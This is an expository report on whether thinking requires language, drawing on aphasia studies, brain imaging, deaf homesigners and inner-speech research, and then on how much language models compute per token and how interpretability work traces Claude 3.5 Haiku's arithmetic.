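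S.O. and S.A. were probably not doing the sums in silent number words, because their trouble with those words would likely have made the sums go wrong. S.O. produced the right written word for only 14% of quantities up to twenty, and S.A. converted fewer than half of the spoken numbers between 20 and 100 into digits. Yet both read and wrote digits up to twenty perfectly, and both could add three-digit numbers. P.R. was better with number words, but he named a quantity by counting up from one until he reached it, and he could not name zero.

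Varley and colleagues reported no scores from healthy people of the same age, so their results can't show that the men's arithmetic was undamaged. S.O., despite his training, solved only 11 of 20 ordinary division problems. But the case against the identity claim and general necessity requires only that someone who cannot use sentence structure can still reason with structured material, and all three men could.

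### Causes and other people's beliefs

Arithmetic may be a special case because it has its own written symbols. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) reviews tests of more everyday reasoning. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal showed S.A., a retired police officer, a picture of an event, such as a car crashed into a tree. He had to point to the likely cause from pictures of an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. After three practice cards with the word "Why?" printed on them, he did fifteen more without instructions. S.A. scored at the 84th percentile on a standard test in which people arrange jumbled pictures into a story, and M.R., another man with severe aphasia, scored at the 64th.

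The researchers also tested whether S.A. could work out that someone else was mistaken. They showed him a pillbox that turned out to contain buttons, and asked what a newcomer would *think* was in it and what was *really* in it. They first had to teach him what the question meant, so they had him guess how many balls were in a bag while he looked at a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", and then count the balls while he looked at a card with the word "really". He made some mistakes on the test itself but did much better than chance. M.R. answered all five of his questions correctly.

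Some psychologists think that children come to understand false beliefs by mastering clauses like "that the ball is under the bed" in "He thinks that the ball is under the bed". Fedorenko and colleagues cite work suggesting that practice with such sentences helps young children pass false-belief tests. Ian Apperly and colleagues tested the idea on a patient, P.H., in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*. P.H. had trouble with these clauses, but he was almost perfect on ordinary false-belief tasks and on a wordless task about what one person thinks another person thinks. Even if children need such clauses to learn about beliefs, adults can evidently reason about beliefs without them.

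Adams points out that these patients must have understood the questions somehow, and worries that they may have used some leftover form of English. When he raised this with Varley, Varley told him that explaining the tasks had taken gestures, drawings and other informal means. Adams accepts that this is evidence against intact language, but notes that once the patients understood a question, they might still have held it in mind as words. Nobody can rule this out, but those words would lack working grammar, and it's hard to see how patients could use a few unordered words to distinguish what the newcomer thinks is in the box from what is really there.

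One experiment tested whether people could communicate without words. Two players each had a token on a grid of nine squares, and only one player knew where both tokens should end up. That player had to show the other player their target only by moving a token. A patient called S.T. succeeded about 80% of the time, both at sending messages and at interpreting them. He could evidently work out what a partner meant, and what a partner would understand, when the message was not put into a sentence.

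### Patients who reason badly

Other studies of aphasia give less support to the idea that people can reason without language. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* summarises earlier case series, which consistently link global aphasia, the most severe kind, with the worst problems with numbers. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports on reasoning about beliefs in fourteen people with a degenerative disease that destroys grammar. They did worse than healthy people at judging whether wordless videos about characters with mistaken beliefs had the right ending. Their ability to repeat sentences best predicted their scores, followed by their performance on tests of attention and working memory.

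Correlations like these are hard to interpret because the brain areas that handle language lie close to others that handle reasoning. A large stroke will often damage both, and degenerative diseases usually affect more than one system, so a patient who loses both language and arithmetic may have lost them for separate reasons. A patient who loses language but can still do arithmetic is harder to reconcile with the claim that language is *necessary* for reasoning, so a few such patients can outweigh a larger number who lost both.

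Juliana Baldo and colleagues make a better objection in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*. They argue that the famous cases of preserved reasoning all involve the wrong patients for testing whether thought requires language. Men such as S.A. had lost grammar but still understood single words, and may have kept some inner speech. In their view, a better test is the rarer patient who can neither match a word to a picture nor produce meaningful language. They find that reasoning is impaired in such patients, while their own patients with severe loss of grammar do relatively well.

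Given this objection, the successful cases are strong evidence that mature reasoning is possible without sentences, but much weaker evidence that it is possible without words. Damage severe enough to destroy the meanings of words may also destroy knowledge of the things those words stand for, so the patients with the most complete loss of language may be the ones in whom it is hardest to show that only language was lost.

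### What the language network does, and when it is quiet

Brain imaging avoids this problem because it can use people with undamaged brains. Researchers first have to find the areas that handle language in each person, which they do with a short task called a *localizer*. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) describe one in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Participants in a scanner read ordinary sentences and strings of pronounceable nonsense, such as "u bizby acworrily midaral", one word at a time. Both require looking at letters and perhaps sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Areas that respond more to the sentences are therefore good candidates for language areas.

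The researchers know roughly where to look from scans of 220 earlier volunteers. Within six broad regions of the person's left hemisphere, they select the tenth of the tissue that responds most strongly to sentences. They can then measure how that tissue responds during any other task. Selecting the tissue separately for each person matters because language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, and averaging across brains can make two neighbouring areas with different jobs look like one area that does both.

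According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the resulting *language network* responds to spoken, written and signed language, and is active both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It is sensitive to the meanings of words and to how they combine. If adults reasoned in language, this network should be active whenever they reason.

The language network responds little during most kinds of thinking that researchers have tested. Fedorenko and colleagues report this for arithmetic, formal logic, working memory tests, reasoning about other people's mental states and reading computer code. Arithmetic, logic and code instead engage the *multiple-demand network*, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. Thinking about what someone else believes engages the *theory-of-mind network*. Neither network responds to language as such. The result for code is the most surprising,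 because a program has a vocabulary and a grammar and often contains English words. In a 2020 experiment, Ivanova and others found that programs produced weak or no responses in the language network.

Pictures are an exception. Ivanova and colleagues showed 21 adults line drawings of simple events, some plausible (a police officer arresting a criminal) and some not (the criminal arresting the officer). Participants judged either whether the event was plausible or whether the picture was drifting left or right. The language network responded more strongly during the plausibility judgements, even though the drawings contained no words. This seems to conflict with Fedorenko and colleagues, who list judgements about objects and events among the tasks that do not engage the network. Perhaps the participants described the drawings to themselves.

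A brain area can be active during a task without doing anything the task requires, so the researchers gave the same drawings to S.A. and P.R., who were by then 68 and 70. S.A. judged 91.0% of them correctly and P.R. 84.6%, against an average of 95.7% for twelve healthy people of similar age. The men then had to say whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting a criminal" matched a drawing. S.A. scored 60.8% and P.R. 46.4%, while healthy people averaged 98.3%. So the men could see who was arresting whom and tell when it was odd, but they couldn't reliably get the same information from a sentence. Both scored below the healthy average on the drawings, P.R. well below it, so language may help people make sense of a scene even if they can manage without it.

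Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication and that complex thought does not depend on it. They add that language can remain largely intact when thinking is impaired, as in people with Williams syndrome, who have an intellectual disability but speak almost normally. This is further evidence against the identity claim, because if thinking were the use of language, people with good language should also think well. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that someone may yet discover a kind of thinking that engages the language areas and that people with aphasia cannot do. Their firmest claims also concern only mature brains.

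### Whether aphasia removes the core of language

Chomsky's followers resist this conclusion for a different reason. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull (2024) replies that Fedorenko and colleagues tested the wrong thing. He relies on Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, a person's knowledge of language, and *performance*, the use of that knowledge. People who speak normally but cannot read still have language. Watumull argues that aphasia may likewise stop people using their language without removing their knowledge of it, which could still be structuring all their thoughts. He holds that none of the evidence from aphasia or brain imaging disproves the claim that thought and language are the same thing.

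Varley and colleagues had already considered a similar possibility, that one mechanism for handling structure serves both language and mathematics, and that brain damage cut language off from it but left digits connected. Alternatively, adults may have a separate mechanism for each. They could not decide between the two explanations, but they doubted that mathematics depends on language even in childhood, because people with developmental language disorders are sometimes good at mathematics.

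S.O. is probably the strongest evidence for Watumull's view. He could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences nearly nine times out of ten, so he had kept some knowledge of grammar. He scored only 32 out of 100 on spoken reversible sentences, but guessing would very rarely produce so low a score, so he may have been applying some rule consistently but wrongly. S.A. and P.R. support his view much less, because they were close to chance even when they only had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

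The analogy with reading also fails for S.A. and P.R. We know that someone who cannot read still has language because she can talk. For these two men, the only remaining evidence of grammatical competence would be their arithmetic and reasoning. Watumull would accept that evidence, because he uses "language" for a general faculty that builds structures out of words, musical notes or numbers, and he describes this faculty as effectively a language of thought. On that definition, S.A. uses language whenever he calculates what is inside a pair of brackets. But anyone who thinks a structured thought would also be using language, so no patient could be a counterexample to the claim that thought requires language.

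We learn little about English or Spanish from a claim that no patient could refute. Fedorenko and colleagues define both language and thought in passing, though Watumull complains that they never do. Fedorenko's group could be right about language in their sense, the use of structured word sequences, even if a more abstract faculty underlies both sentences and arithmetic. In that case, their opponent's view would be closer to Fodor's than to Plato's.

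If a single mechanism built the structure of both sentences and arithmetic, we might expect the same brain areas to respond to both, but imaging mostly shows different ones. The mechanism could still lie outside the language network, or be too fine-grained for a scanner to detect. According to Adams, P.R. could solve 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4] but failed to learn an invented grammar in which AB, AABB and AAABBB were correct sequences. A general faculty for nested structure ought to handle both. But the researchers played the sequences as sounds, and damage to language areas often affects hearing. When they used coloured shapes instead, learning improved somewhat.

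Adams also describes a 1973 study in which people with global aphasia learned a system of cut-out paper symbols. They could not understand a simple English sentence, but after about a month most could use symbols for "same" and "different", and most went on to learn negation. They eventually arranged and understood three-symbol messages such as "Andrea stir water" with about 80% accuracy. Watumull could say that they were using their language faculty through the symbols instead of through English. Fodor could say that they had the inner code all along, and that the symbols let them express it when English no longer did. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, but it does show that someone who has lost English can still use symbols and a simple word order.

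### Growing up with little or no language

All these patients learned language as children, so they cannot show whether people need language to acquire concepts such as *seven* or *mistaken belief*. Answering that question requires studying people who grew up without a full language.

Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some of these children spend years with little access to any language. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that this does great harm, partly because children learn much of what they know through language. But they also report that people deprived of language can learn mathematics, understand chains of causes and reason about relations between things, sometimes after delays. Thought in general therefore does not seem to require language in childhood either, though children may still need language to acquire particular abilities.

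The best evidence comes from Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and no shared sign language. Each developed a *homesign*, a set of gestures for communicating with hearing relatives. When new schools brought deaf children together in Managua, the pupils began to create a common language, which younger pupils then made richer. Some deaf adults never joined the signing community and still have only homesign.

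In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four of these adults, who used money and lived among people who count. The researchers asked them to retell stories in which a number mattered and to put out the same number of objects as the experimenter. The homesigners were accurate up to three. Above that they were often wrong but usually close, and they held up approximately the right number of fingers. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and deaf people who had grown up with American Sign Language could both do the tasks, so neither lack of schooling nor deafness can explain the errors.

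Exact number may depend on having a list to count with rather than on language as a whole. Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas tested thirty deaf Nicaraguan adults whose counting skills varied, and ten hearing people, on matching and counting. They concluded that a person needs a memorised sequence of number symbols, and that living in a culture that uses numbers is not enough. Even a homemade sequence of pictorial gestures will do, and adults can still learn one. The homesigners therefore lacked a count list, which languages normally supply but which doesn't require sentences. This also explains why S.A. and S.O. could still calculate after losing their fluency with number words, since they had kept the digits.

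Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas published the corresponding study of beliefs in 2009. They compared adults from the first group of pupils, who had learned the new sign language in its early form, with adolescents who had learned a later and fuller version. The adults used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Participants had to choose the right ending for picture stories in which a character was mistaken, a task that required very little language. The adults generally failed, despite decades of experience with other people, while the adolescents did much better. Two years later, some of the adults had learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved too.

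The improvement is the most persuasive evidence because it compares people with themselves. It suggests that learning to talk about beliefs helps people reason about them, even in adulthood, but it doesn't show how. A sign for "think" might give a person a new way to represent a belief, or it might only let her take part in conversations where she hears what others believe and learns that they are sometimes wrong. In the second case, language would help by providing evidence about minds. If the looking-time studies of infants and apes hold up, they also suggest that some sensitivity to false beliefs can exist without any language.

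The evidence therefore supports the acquisition claim, at least for exact numbers above three and for reasoning explicitly about mistaken beliefs. But the claim is weaker than it might seem, because learning exact numbers appears to depend on having a sequence of symbols, and reasoning about mistaken beliefs may depend on what people learn from conversation. Neither result supports Davidson's view that a creature without language has no beliefs. A homesigner who tries to match seven objects and puts out eight presumably believes that the two sets match.

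### Words as aids to sorting

The assistance claim has better support. In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked people to learn which drawings of aliens to approach and which to avoid. Everyone found out after each choice whether it was right. Some people also saw a nonsense name for each of the two types, and they learned faster, although the names added no information beyond what they could learn from the feedback. Learning where each type lived did not have the same effect. Names seem to help people notice what the members of a category have in common.

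Names also help children reason about relations. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which an experimenter called the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". The labels drew attention to size, and the children could then solve problems they otherwise found too hard. Teaching non-human primates a symbol for "same" has also helped them succeed at similar tasks. Since the animals had no grammar, the benefit may come from having a stable symbol for a relation, whether or not it belongs to a language.

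If words still help adults sort things, people who have trouble finding words should do worse at some kinds of sorting. In 2013 Lupyan and Daniel Mirman compared twelve people with aphasia and twelve healthy people matched for age and education. Participants had to choose every picture in a set of twenty that fitted a description. The people with aphasia had no special difficulty with categories such as farm animals, whose members resemble one another in many ways. They did worse with categories such as green things, whose members share only one feature, so choosing both a frog and a lime means ignoring their differences. The more trouble they had naming things, the worse they did, but the overall severity of their aphasia made no such difference.

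Fedorenko and colleagues think the evidence from aphasia counts against any critical role for language in categorisation. They are right if "critical" means that people cannot categorise without language, since the patients could still pick out green things. But a word such as "green" may make it easier to focus on one feature and ignore the others. This help would be measurable, and losing it would affect the same patients who are cited as counterexamples to the claim that thought requires language.

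### People who report no inner voice

Some people say they do not experience their thinking as the silent conversation Plato described. In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for the lack of experienced inner speech. They used a questionnaire to select 46 adults who reported very little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, and compared the two groups on four tasks.

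The groups differed on two tasks. People with little inner speech remembered fewer words from short lists. They also found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, which requires imagining how the words sound. The difference in memory disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the task, so speaking aloud may serve the same purpose as inner speech.

The other two tasks showed no such difference. In one, participants had to switch between adding and subtracting. Earlier experiments had suggested that people manage such switches by silently reminding themselves what to do next, but participants with little inner speech did equally well. The other tested whether an animal's category affects how quickly people can tell two pictures apart. People without a strong inner voice may have other ways to keep track of what they are doing, such as tapping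 a finger or picturing the next step.

Self-reports are weak evidence of what is going on in someone's head, and Watumull relies on this to argue that a person who hears no inner voice may still be constructing thoughts in language unconsciously. He borrows an example from Karl Popper, whose manuscripts were full of corrections, while Bertrand Russell's had page after page without any. Popper guessed that Russell had tried and rejected just as many wordings, only faster and perhaps unconsciously.

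This could be true, and the experiment can't rule it out. But Watumull also treats our experience of forming thoughts by putting them into words as something no experiment could challenge, and then says that "introspection is not infallible" when people report no such experience. If people can be wrong about lacking inner speech, they can also be wrong about how much it matters to their thinking. An inner voice could accompany thinking that happens in some other form.

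The experiment does count against the version of the identity claim that most people find intuitive, that thought is the inner voice they hear. It also gives little support to partial necessity. The groups differed on only two tasks, both about words, where inner speech would be useful under any theory. People who reported almost no inner speech could still remember words and judge rhymes, though less well.

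## How much computation lies behind one word of output

Nobody can measure how much of a person's thinking her inner voice leaves out. With a language model, anyone who knows its design can count what it computes for each word and compare the total with what the word conveys. The comparison gives a numerical version of the lossy-output argument:

1. A model with about a trillion parameters performs an enormous number of operations for each word it writes.
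2. A word carries only a few bits of information.
3. So most of what the model computes is not in its words.
4. So if the model thinks, its thinking is not its language.

The first two premises are true, although the obvious figures for both are too high. The trouble starts with the third step.

### The arithmetic for one token

A model's total parameter count can overstate the computation behind each token, because many large models are *mixtures of experts*. In these models, a layer has many smaller networks in place of one multilayer perceptron, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token. The computer must keep all 47 billion in memory, but it does only as much arithmetic as it would for an ordinary model with 13 billion.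 Mistral (2026), the company behind Mixtral, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion, or about 5%, are active.

For each token, the model uses each active parameter in roughly two operations, multiplying it by a number from the current vector and adding the product to a running total. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so it performs about 104 billion operations per token. This count excludes the comparisons that attention makes between positions, which increase with the length of the text.

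The rest of the calculation needs a model's vocabulary and the length of its vectors. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives both for a smaller model, from the Korean company Upstage. Solar Open has 102.6 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If each number takes up 16 bits, as is common, then:

operations per token ≈ 2 × 12 billion = 24 billion

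most bits that one token can carry = log₂(196,608) ≈ 17.6

storage for one hidden state = 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

Solar Open performs more than a billion operations for every bit it could write. At every layer, it computes a new hidden state that takes up about 3,700 times as much space as the output token.

### How much a token really conveys

The ceiling of 17.6 bits applies only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and a model in that condition would write gibberish. The average information in a sampled token is the *entropy* of the model's probabilities:

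H = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t).

Suppose a model that has just read the spider sentence gives "8" a probability of 90% and "eight" a probability of 10%. Then H is about 0.47 bits. Ordinary prose is harder to predict. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their mistakes that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A token of English is about four characters long, so by his estimate it would carry about two to five bits.

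Human speech also conveys little information per second. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues studied recordings of people reading the same short texts in 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, and got about 39 bits per second. Languages with faster speech, such as Japanese, tend to convey less information per syllable, so languages differ less in information rate than in speed. The true rate is probably below 39 bits, because the calculation uses only the previous syllable to predict the next one, and listeners use much more context. By Shannon's estimate, someone speaking English at 150 words per minute conveys roughly 9 to 19 bits per second.

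The comparison with speech is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument against language as a medium of thought. A speaker's brain also does vastly more than her words convey, so the same four steps would show that people don't think in language, without any evidence from patients with aphasia. But a philosopher who believes that people think in silent English can accept every number. In her view, the activity of many neurons makes each silent word possible, just as muscle control makes each spoken word possible, but the thinking is in the words. To refute her, one would have to show that some of the activity is itself thinking, and the ratio of operations to bits doesn't show that.

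### Where the information is lost

The figure of 65,536 bits is also misleading because it is the hidden state's capacity, and the state may hold much less information. For example, if each of the eleven words in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is one token, Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens allows 196,608¹¹ texts of that length, or about 2¹⁹³. The text and the parameters together determine every hidden state, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so the state at "is" can take at most about 2¹⁹³ values. Identifying one of them requires at most about 193 bits, and far fewer if the text has to be sensible English. The state can't use the other 65,000 or so bits of its capacity after so short a text.

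Someone who has the parameters and the text can therefore recompute every hidden state without losing any information. Recovering the text from a hidden state looks harder. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer's linear steps, normalisation and attention can all turn different inputs into the same output, so the model as a whole is not invertible for arbitrary inputs. In practice, though, the inputs always come from sequences of tokens, and restricting a function's inputs can make it invertible. For example, squaring 3 and −3 gives 9 in both cases, but if the only inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output always identifies the input.

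*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that standard transformers are *injective* on sequences of tokens, meaning that two different texts never produce the same hidden state at their last position. For the proof to hold, the functions inside the model must be smooth in a strict mathematical sense, text length must be limited, the parameters must start from random values drawn from a continuous range, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary steps. Even then, the result holds "almost surely", which means with probability 1. Some parameter settings do make two texts collide, but they take up none of the space of possible settings, just as a line takes up none of a page's area. A random start has zero probability of landing on one of these settings, and the proof shows that training doesn't move the model onto one. The researchers also made billions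 of comparisons in six models and found no collisions.

Injectivity makes it possible to recover a text from the hidden states at all its positions. The first state depends only on the first token, so one can run each token in the vocabulary through the model until one produces that state. One then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on.

The theorem treats hidden states as lists of exact numbers, but computers round those numbers, so "lossless" is strictly true only of the idealised model. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. Beyond a length of about 3,700 tokens, Solar Open's vocabulary allows more texts than that, so some of them must share a final hidden state. Most of those texts would be gibberish, and the chance of meeting such a pair is tiny.

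So almost no information is lost between the text and the hidden state, and little need be lost between the final hidden state and the scores. Solar Open computes 196,608 scores from 4,096 numbers. Because there are far more equations than unknowns, someone who had the output layer and all the scores could normally work out the vector that produced them. Most of the information is lost when the software picks one token and discards the scores. This fits what Fedzechkina and colleagues found with their probes.

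A model's output is therefore lossy unless the reader has both the whole conversation and the model's parameters. Human speech is lossy for everyone, because nobody has a complete description of a speaker's brain or a record of everything that has happened to her.

A hidden state can express something that the text determines but doesn't state. Computing it from the text therefore doesn't mean that the model never leaves language. A sudoku puzzle, for example, determines its solution, so in Shannon's sense the solution adds no information to the puzzle. Solving it still takes work, and someone who has only the puzzle can't say what goes in the top left corner. Similarly, the words "the animal that spins webs" determine the answer for anyone who knows about spiders, but the model still has to work it out. Shannon information is a poor measure of thinking because it counts only what a reader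 with unlimited time could not already have worked out.

### A silent choice

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the fact that the text determines the hidden state. They imagine a user who asks a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors without revealing its choice. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user then asks what it chose. Did the model have a choice in mind before it wrote one down?

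They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output and that the visible text does not determine. To measure it, they use *conditional mutual information*, which is how much the hidden state would help someone predict the next token if she already knew the text:

I(state ; next token | text) = 0.

The state adds zero information beyond the text, because a reader who knew the text and could do the computation could work out the state. By this definition, a standard language model has no thoughts.

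The formula is correct, but the definition excludes too much. A woman who works out 17 × 24 in her head gets 408, as anyone who knows arithmetic could have predicted. Under the definition, her working would not count as a thought if the question and her knowledge of arithmetic determined it. Jahrens and Martinetz want to exclude reflexes, habits and biases, which they consider hardwired, but mental arithmetic is neither hardwired nor random.

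Jahrens and Martinetz make a stronger case about a model that claims to have silently chosen rock, paper or scissors. Training pushes the model to match how often people give each answer in such a conversation, so its probabilities stay spread over all three. If we rerun the conversation from just before the answer, the model may give a different one. It can stick to one option only if the text somehow favours that option. They also give the example of x² − 4x + 3 = 0, which one can solve by factoring or with the quadratic formula. If the model is likely to begin with either method, it cannot commit its computation to one until the software has sampled the words that announce it.

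A random draw settles the choice, and the draw need not produce a word. This therefore only looks like a small case of partial necessity, in which a model has to write in order to decide. Jahrens and Martinetz themselves propose adding a random vector at the start of each conversation and training the model to use it to settle such choices. The vector would then supply the randomness that now comes from sampling a word.

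### The forecast that prints "rain"

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into millions of cells, repeatedly computes the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity in each, and may then print one word, "rain". Like a language model, it performs a huge number of operations to produce a few bits of output, and the output leaves out nearly everything it computed. Yet few people would infer that the simulation has been thinking in a medium other than language.

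The argument applies only if the model thinks, so its defender can answer that the simulation doesn't think and the case is irrelevant. But then the amount of hidden computation does not help show where the thinking is. Some of a model's computation, such as tracking whether a bracket is open, surely has more to do with producing text than with thinking about anything. To reach the conclusion, we need to know which hidden states, if any, take part in thinking.

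A system can also give intelligent answers with almost no computation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass for an intelligent person just by looking up replies. The simulation, by contrast, does plenty of processing but nothing we would call thought. The amount of computation is therefore a bad guide to whether a system thinks, which depends on how the system gets to its answer.

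In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) says he thinks that language models do show sparks of intelligence, but that the evidence for this comes from what researchers find inside them. He is responding to a group at Microsoft who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we already have good reason to think that her brain works much like an adult's. We don't have that background knowledge about a language model, so its good answers could be mimicry. Grzankowski gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse who tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2. Hans was responding to unintended cues from the people around him, which nobody could have learned from the number of taps.

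### What would make it thinking

A model's hidden computation counts as inference over knowledge of the world only if some of its states represent things, the model uses those states to draw conclusions, and this use extends to new cases.

The best-known evidence on the first point is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They trained probes to identify from the model's hidden states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the hidden states to represent a flipped disc, the moves the model predicted changed to suit the new position.

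*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses the Othello model as a test case for the main philosophical theories of representation. It draws from these theories five conditions for a state to count as a representation. First, the state must carry information about the world. Second, it must help cause what the system does. Third, reasoning with it should follow the patterns of everyday psychology, so that someone who believes an animal is a spider, and that spiders have eight legs, tends to conclude that the animal has eight legs. Fourth, its structure should mirror that of what it represents, as the relations between a model's states for colours might mirror the relations between the colours. Fifth, it should have come to carry its information through a process of selection, comparable to the evolution of an animal's parts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language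 models meet all five conditions, with training as the process of selection.

The weather simulation would do rather well on this list. Its numbers carry information about the atmosphere, they cause the forecast, and they have the structure of the thing they describe. Its developers have also presumably kept the versions that forecast best. If the simulation isn't thinking, then either it fails the condition about everyday reasoning, or representing the world takes much less than thinking about it. (Goldstein and Levinstein agree that representations alone don't amount to a mind.)

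The difference seems to be that the simulation can use what it represents for only one purpose. It uses the humidity over Lisbon to calculate the humidity an hour later, but it can't conclude that tomorrow's picnic is a bad idea. A person who believes it will rain can draw that conclusion and many others. Language models can be tested in the same way. If a hidden state stands for spiders, replacing it should change the model's answers about what the animal eats and how it catches its prey, as well as how many legs it has, even in sentences unlike any in the training text. Systems can pass this test to different degrees, and under this report's permissive definition, a sufficiently versatile forecasting program would begin to count as thinking.

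### Philosophers who disagree

The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, but it developed an internal representation of the board. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models are not designed to represent the world, only to produce convincing text. If that argument infers what a model can do from its training objective, it commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warned about.

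A better version of the objection concerns what the states represent. On the last of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions, a state's content depends on what training selected for. Training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking what people write about spiders. This usually agrees with the facts, but where people repeat a common mistake, training rewards the mistake. So a state might represent spiders or only what people say about them, and later training that rewards correct answers would favour the first without guaranteeing it. Either way, the state represents something, which is enough for asking what form the model's inferences take.

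John Searle's objection would apply however well a model predicted. In his Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces perfect replies without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that no program could understand anything merely by following rules for symbols. Grzankowski concludes from such examples that a merely clever machine lacks both flexibility, including the ability to learn, and sensitivity to what its symbols mean. He thinks that models have made important progress on the first and seem to be making progress on the second, though he still takes seriously the worry that they lack it. Searle would not have accepted this kind of progress, because he would have regarded even the right inner structure as only more symbols. Goldstein and Levinstein set aside theories on which all representation depends on conscious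 experience, because it is difficult to say whether an AI system could have the required experience, and no probe or intervention is likely to settle that.

Whether models have beliefs is a separate dispute, and the case for them is weaker there. On nearly every theory, belief requires a disposition to act as well as a representation. Someone who believes that a bridge is unsafe will, other things being equal, take another route. A chatbot acts mostly by producing sentences, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether those sentences are stable enough to be best explained by goals. If a chatbot recommends the bridge or warns against it depending on how the user words the question, it is hard to say what it believes. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive, since some games call for planning, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are less cautious, arguing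 that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Grzankowski would probably regard this argument as relying on behaviour alone.

Researchers can ask whether the states that carry a system's inferences behave like words without first settling whether the system has beliefs. A system could represent an animal as a spider and infer that it has eight legs without having any goals that this conclusion would serve. Davidson would not have called this thought, since he held that thought requires belief, but it would still be inference.

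## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, rhymes and answers in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the states that carry inferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They followed its steps as it added two numbers, named a state capital, finished a couplet and gave the opposite of a word in three languages.

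### Tracing a computation through a replacement model

A transformer's artificial neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons in a more readable form. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works. The transcoder has 30 million *features*. Each responds to one direction in the hidden states and, ideally, stands for one recognisable property or concept. A feature stays at zero unless the hidden state h points far enough in the feature's direction w:

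activity = w · h if that is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original perceptrons' output while using as few active features as possible. On average, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at each token. People label a feature by reading passages in which it is active, so a feature that responds to mentions of Texas is labeled "Texas".

Putting the transcoder in place of the perceptrons gives a *replacement model*. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model and add correction terms wherever the imitation falls short, so that the output matches. With attention fixed, one feature affects another in a simple way:

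effect of A on B = activity of A × weight from A to B.

The effects that reach B add up to its total input. The researchers can therefore draw an *attribution graph*, with features as points and effects as arrows, and work backwards from the answer. They delete the parts that matter least and group features with similar meanings.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppress or insert a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They usually suppress a feature by pushing its value below zero, often to the negative of its original value.

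### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, using several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates another for a sum near 92. A second path uses only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

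The feature for a pair of endings works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this extra step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect directly that two digits add up to 5. Its input would be some amount f from the first digit plus some amount g from the second, and whatever those amounts are,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

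If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be above it too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So the model has to recognise particular pairs first, then group those with the same total.

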